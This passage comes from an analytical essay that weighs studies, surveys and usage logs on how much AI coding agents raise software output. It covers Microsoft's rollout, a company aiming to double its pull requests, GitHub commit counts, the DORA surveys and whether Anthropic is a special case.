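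Google's earlier statements are harder to use as evidence. In April, Pichai said engineers had finished one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year before. Google chose that example, and Semafor called such claims "pretty impossible to fact-check". Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) describes engineers as "building at a faster velocity" but gives no number.

### Microsoft's rollout

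In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January 5 and April 29, 2026. During that time, engineers could use Copilot CLI, an agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and some could also use Claude Code.

For their main estimate, the researchers took engineers who used either agent in the first week and predicted how many pull requests they would have merged without it. They based the prediction on 15 months of earlier data and the output of colleagues who never used either agent. The early adopters merged 24 percent more than predicted, with an interval of 14.5 to 33.7 percent. The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference small enough to be noise.

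This method removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as holidays, but not of anything that affected only the adopters, such as a big project that the keenest engineers started in January. The researchers tested for this by pretending that the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found no effect at that date. That makes a lasting difference between the groups unlikely, but something else could still have affected only the adopters in January.

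A second analysis compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15 percent more in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50 percent more when they used one on five days or more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call this an association, because engineers with a lot of code to write in a given week have more reason to use an agent and also more to merge.

In weeks when engineers used Claude Code, the gain was 11 percent, compared with 25 percent for Copilot CLI. The researchers disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot CLI. The engineers also weren't assigned a tool at random. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) criticizes comparisons of agents on GitHub because they mix the effects of the model, the tool and the people. Microsoft's study compares the same people using each tool, but they may have used them for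 different kinds of work. Soon after the study ended, Microsoft told most of its engineers to switch from Claude Code to Copilot CLI.

All these engineers had been able to use older versions of Copilot for years. The 24 percent is therefore the gain from adding an agent to other AI tools, and the total gain from AI is probably larger.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months by using AI. The company did not limit AI spending. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

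Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. In its simplest form:

log y = α + τ + β × A + ε

Here y is the number of pull requests a developer opened in a month, α is that developer's usual level, and τ accounts for whatever affected everyone that month. A, β and ε work as in METR's regression, so the estimated gain is a factor of e^β. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while colleagues who haven't adopted it go from 20 to 24. Her output grew 1.5-fold and theirs 1.2-fold, so the estimated gain from AI is a factor of 1.5/1.2 = 1.25.

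The answer depends heavily on how one makes the comparison:

| Comparison | Pull requests per developer, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025, with no adjustment | 2.09 |
| Each developer's own earlier output, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 |
| The same, also adjusting for every calendar month | 1.46 |
| Average over all the months a developer used AI, adjusting for every calendar month | 1.22 |
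| Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted | 1.14 and 1.18 |

He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. The last two figures are not statistically significant at the usual level, and the researchers think the methods behind them understate a gain that grows with use. The gain does seem to grow, since output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. But developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, and productive people may simply use more AI.

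The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent.

By April 2026, AI wrote about 90 percent of this company's pull requests, according to its own labels. That is close to the share in Anthropic's prospectus. The company's output per developer had roughly doubled. By lines changed, the gain at April's level of AI use was about 2.2-fold, while Anthropic reported 8-fold for the second quarter.

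### Open-source projects and test logs

Studies of public projects generally find smaller or shorter-lived gains, mostly with older tools. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 projects on GitHub, where most open-source programmers keep their code, and estimated that 22 to 29 percent had used one. Most projects use agents lightly. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) found that only 25 of 2,361 projects passed a benchmark of 36 agent-written pull requests per person in three months. By comparison, Boris Cherny of Anthropic says he shipped 49 pull requests in two days.

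*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* found that when an agent was a project's first visible AI tool, monthly commits rose by 36 percent and lines added by 77 percent, relative to similar projects. Projects that had already used AI editors saw no significant change in either. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* found that projects adopting the Cursor editor added 29 percent more lines, with no significant rise in commits. Both studies used comparison projects, which help rule out general trends, but projects may adopt AI tools during a burst of interest that would raise output anyway. Researchers also miss AI use that leaves no trace in the code.

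CircleCI (2026), whose service automatically tests code when programmers change it, analyzed 28 million test runs from more than 22,000 organizations in September 2025. The average number of runs per day was 59 percent higher than a year earlier. The top 5 percent of teams nearly doubled theirs, but the median team gained only 4 percent. The logs don't record which teams used AI, so they can't show that it caused the growth. The gap between the average and the median shows how a few very active teams can raise an average like Anthropic's 45-fold figure.

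More activity did not always mean more finished software. At the median team, activity on feature branches (separate copies for changes in progress) rose by 15 percent, while activity on the main branch (the shared version) fell by 7 percent, according to Thoughtworks. The consultancy sponsored the report and advises companies on such problems.

### The DORA surveys

Google's DORA research program has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. The surveys cover throughput (roughly how quickly and often a team delivers changes) and instability (roughly how often those changes fail and need repair).

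In the 2024 survey, every 25-point increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent lower throughput and 7.2 percent lower stability, as Dubach recounts in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. By 2025 the link with throughput had turned positive, but the link with instability remained. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), which drew on nearly 5,000 responses and over 100 hours of qualitative data, describes AI as an "amplifier" that strengthens good organizations and worsens the problems of struggling ones. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed had improved before stability, because teams always feel pressure to move faster.

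The change between the two surveys could reflect better tools, more practice, or different respondents. Both surveys rely on what people say about their own teams, and a well-run team may both adopt AI sooner and deliver faster for other reasons. The surveys are good evidence that AI use correlates with speed and instability, but they are weak evidence of how much AI contributes to either.

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found a similar problem in company logs from the same period, covering more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. Developers on teams that used AI heavily finished 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more pull requests, but delivery across their organizations did not improve, according to Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. Dubach adds that review time rose by 91 percent. The gain in pull requests was more than four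 times the gain in tasks.

The newest large survey, run by Atlassian in 2026, is less encouraging. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year. The tools probably didn't get worse. People who have used AI for two years may now compare it with last year's AI instead of with working by hand, or different people may have answered the survey.

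### GitHub's extra commits

Programmers pushed 986 million commits to GitHub in 2025, according to GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*. In early April 2026 Willison quoted GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as saying that commits had reached 275 million a week, or 14 billion a year at that pace. That is 14 times the 2025 total.

Two other measures on the same site grew much less, each roughly doubling. Programmers merged about 43 million pull requests a month in the 2025 data, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* (2025), and 90 million in spring 2026, according to Basil's Workshop's *Ninety Million Pull Requests*. Daigle said that GitHub Actions, which runs tests and other automatic jobs, had gone from 1 billion minutes a week in 2025 to 2.1 billion. Agents may be committing a lot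 of code that nobody proposes for merging.

Some of the 14-fold rise may also come from a change in how commits are counted. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) gives 27.7 million public commits for one week in September 2025. That is a rate of 1.4 billion a year, well above GitHub's total for public and private code together. By the week of March 16, 2026, weekly public commits had roughly doubled to 57.8 million, and Claude Code's share had risen from 0.7 to 4.5 percent. Commits credited to all AI tools together made up about 5 percent of that week's total, so they can account for at most a tenth of the growth. The rest must come from people, other automation, or AI tools that the commits don't credit.

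None of these numbers measures value, because a commit counts once whether it fixes a bank's payment system or a typo. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that four projects went from 151 commits to 752 after adopting an agent, about a fivefold increase, but warns against treating its simple before-and-after comparisons as the size of an effect.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organization where AI-generated code went from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, which would be a 45-fold increase in the annual rate. Anthropic's multiple happens to be the same, but it counts all code per engineer. The person who described the organization's increase said, "I also don't know what the delta is worth."

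### Why Anthropic may be a special case

Anthropic's spending on its own product would be hard for most companies to match. In April 2026, the value of its internal Claude use at customer prices passed its payroll, excluding stock-based pay. Business Standard reported that this use rose 250-fold from January to September, which averages a doubling every month. If growth was steady, September's use was worth about 32 times April's, or about 20 times payroll after allowing for new staff.

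The company that set out to double its output spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. That is about 6 percent of pay if a developer there costs $15,000 a month. Anthropic's figure passed 100 percent the same month, but the two aren't directly comparable because Anthropic's includes experiments, training data and every department. Neither company rationed its engineers' use, so a budget alone doesn't explain the gap. A company that develops AI has far more work that can use computing power than one that sells customer-service software.

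A customer also pays full price for tokens. Suppose an engineer's work is worth what it costs to employ her. If her employer spent the same amount on tokens, her useful output would have to double for the employer to break even. Anthropic pays less than list price for its computing, and it also expects a return from developing its next model faster.

Anthropic's staff also differ from most programmers. Anthropic describes its engineers as "among the best in the world at building these systems", and they get some models, such as Mythos Preview, before the public does. If Claude Code handles a task badly, they can ask its developers for a fix. Testing new versions also increases usage, and sometimes the amount of code written, without making anyone more productive.

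The age of the code may also matter. Anthropic's records of merged code begin in 2021, while a bank or an airline may depend on software from the 1990s. At the company studied by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022. The gain in older repositories was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Who succeeds with Claude Code

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by the public gives some idea of which of these advantages other people share. Claude read each transcript, rated the person's expertise at the task, and judged whether the session succeeded. The strictest measure, verified success, also required hard evidence such as passing tests or committed work.

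| Person's rated expertise | Verified success | At least partial success | Abandoned after hitting trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15 percent | 77 percent | 19 percent |
| Intermediate and above | 28 to 33 percent | 91 to 92 percent | 5 to 7 percent |

Most of the benefit comes from moving beyond novice level, since experts do only slightly better than intermediates. Expertise here means knowing the task, so an accountant who tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert even if she has never written code. In sessions that produced code, software professionals reached verified success 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. Managers did slightly better than software professionals, perhaps because they are used to delegating, or because they more often tell Claude that it has done what they wanted.

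That suggests people do not need to be exceptional engineers to get useful work out of Claude Code, which weakens one reason for treating Anthropic as a special case. But the expertise ratings may be partly circular. Claude rates people partly by whether they correct it or it corrects them, and someone whose session goes badly is more likely to look like a novice. Anthropic compared only sessions of similar type, value and subject, which helps control for differences between tasks but does not address this problem.

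The study also can't show whether anyone used the code afterward or whether it was worth anything. It estimates that the average session's work became 27 percent more valuable between October 2025 and April 2026, based on what similar jobs cost on a freelance marketplace. That estimate reflects what people asked for and doesn't measure how much time they saved.

### The case for a delay

Other companies may be at an earlier stage of adopting AI. DORA's 2026 report on the return from AI investment describes a "J-curve", in which productivity dips for the first one to three months and then climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026) explains that teams need time to learn the tools, check more code, and adapt their testing and approval steps to the larger volume. Any study that stops after a few months will therefore include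 the dip but miss some of the later gains.

Much of the discouraging evidence also predates the models of late 2025. The Faros data come from June 2025 and CircleCI's from September. Microsoft's engineers, who used newer agents, kept their gains for at least four months. Anthropic's output per engineer was flat until 2025, so an outside observer early that year would have concluded that AI was doing little there too.

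Dubach recalls that companies bought computers for a decade or more before productivity statistics improved in the mid-1990s, but doubts that coding tools are comparable. Computers replaced whole manual processes, whereas coding tools speed up only one step. Dubach cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, published in February 2026, in which more than 80 percent said AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the previous three years.

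In April 2026, the company that doubled its pull requests was about where Anthropic had been at the end of 2025, by lines of code per developer. Anthropic went from there to 8 times its old volume in about six months. If the difference is mainly timing, that company's developers should be changing about 8 times as many lines as before AI by around the end of 2026, which gives a rough test of how long the delay is.
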